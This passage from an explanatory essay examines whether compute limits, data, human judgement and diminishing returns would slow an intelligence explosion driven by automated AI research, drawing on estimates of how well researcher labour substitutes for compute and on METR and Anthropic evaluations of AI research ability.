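| 0.5 (labour replaces compute poorly) | 2.0 times | 2.2 times |

In the bottom row, no amount of labour could raise output more than 2.2-fold. The first tenfold increase in labour would double output, and the second would add almost nothing. Telling which row is correct after one tenfold increase would require measuring research output well enough to distinguish a 2.0-fold rise from a 3.5-fold rise.

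Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of their model and got opposite answers. In one, labour and compute could easily replace each other. In the other, which allowed for the possibility that useful experiments have to grow with the size of the best AI models, labour was a poor substitute for compute. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

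The choice between the two versions depends on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of transformers with older networks suggests that small experiments can mislead, since the transformers' advantage was much smaller on a small computer than it appears to be on a large one. An ideal study would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues concede that this would be expensive, and suggest that companies could instead ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

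Data could become a limit if, as one researcher argues, most algorithmic progress is progress in data. Filtering web text seems to bring a one-time gain, because once a developer has removed the useless pages, there is little left to remove. Post-training is more open-ended. AI systems could help design new practice problems and the programs that grade them, so better models might themselves relieve a shortage of data.

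Human judgement is harder to replace. Employees told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people rather than by contributing on its own, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. According to McCandlish's summary, METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

This limits the gain even when AI is extremely fast at everything else. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of her time deciding what to study and whether to believe the results, and AI makes the other nine-tenths 100 times as fast. She would finish her work about nine times as fast. Infinitely fast AI would raise this only to ten times, and any further gain would have to come from better or faster decisions.

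There is some evidence that models are getting better at those decisions. Anthropic compared Claude's choices about the next step in a research project with those its researchers had made. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. But choosing the next step within a project is easier than choosing the project, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment failed mainly at recognising that their whole approach was not working.

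Finally, the rate at which ideas become harder to find may increase. The return to research in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation already includes the usual rate, but that rate could change if AI improves only some parts of the work. They call the result a growth spurt. Suppose a training run spends half its compute on calculations that AI can make more efficient and half on ones that it can't. Even if AI eliminated the compute needed for the first half, the run would still need half as much compute as before. Efficiency would double quickly and then stop improving. Some routines also have a fixed limit. One that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

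Better algorithms may also need more training compute to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic efficiency. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising efficiency again, to 1,000, adds nothing until the company has more compute. If this formula held, automated researchers would soon run out of improvements the company could use.

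They also offer a more hopeful reading of the same evidence. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year and looked for methods that would take advantage of it. If so, a laboratory whose compute stopped growing could have its researchers, human or automated, look for methods that make better use of the compute it already has.
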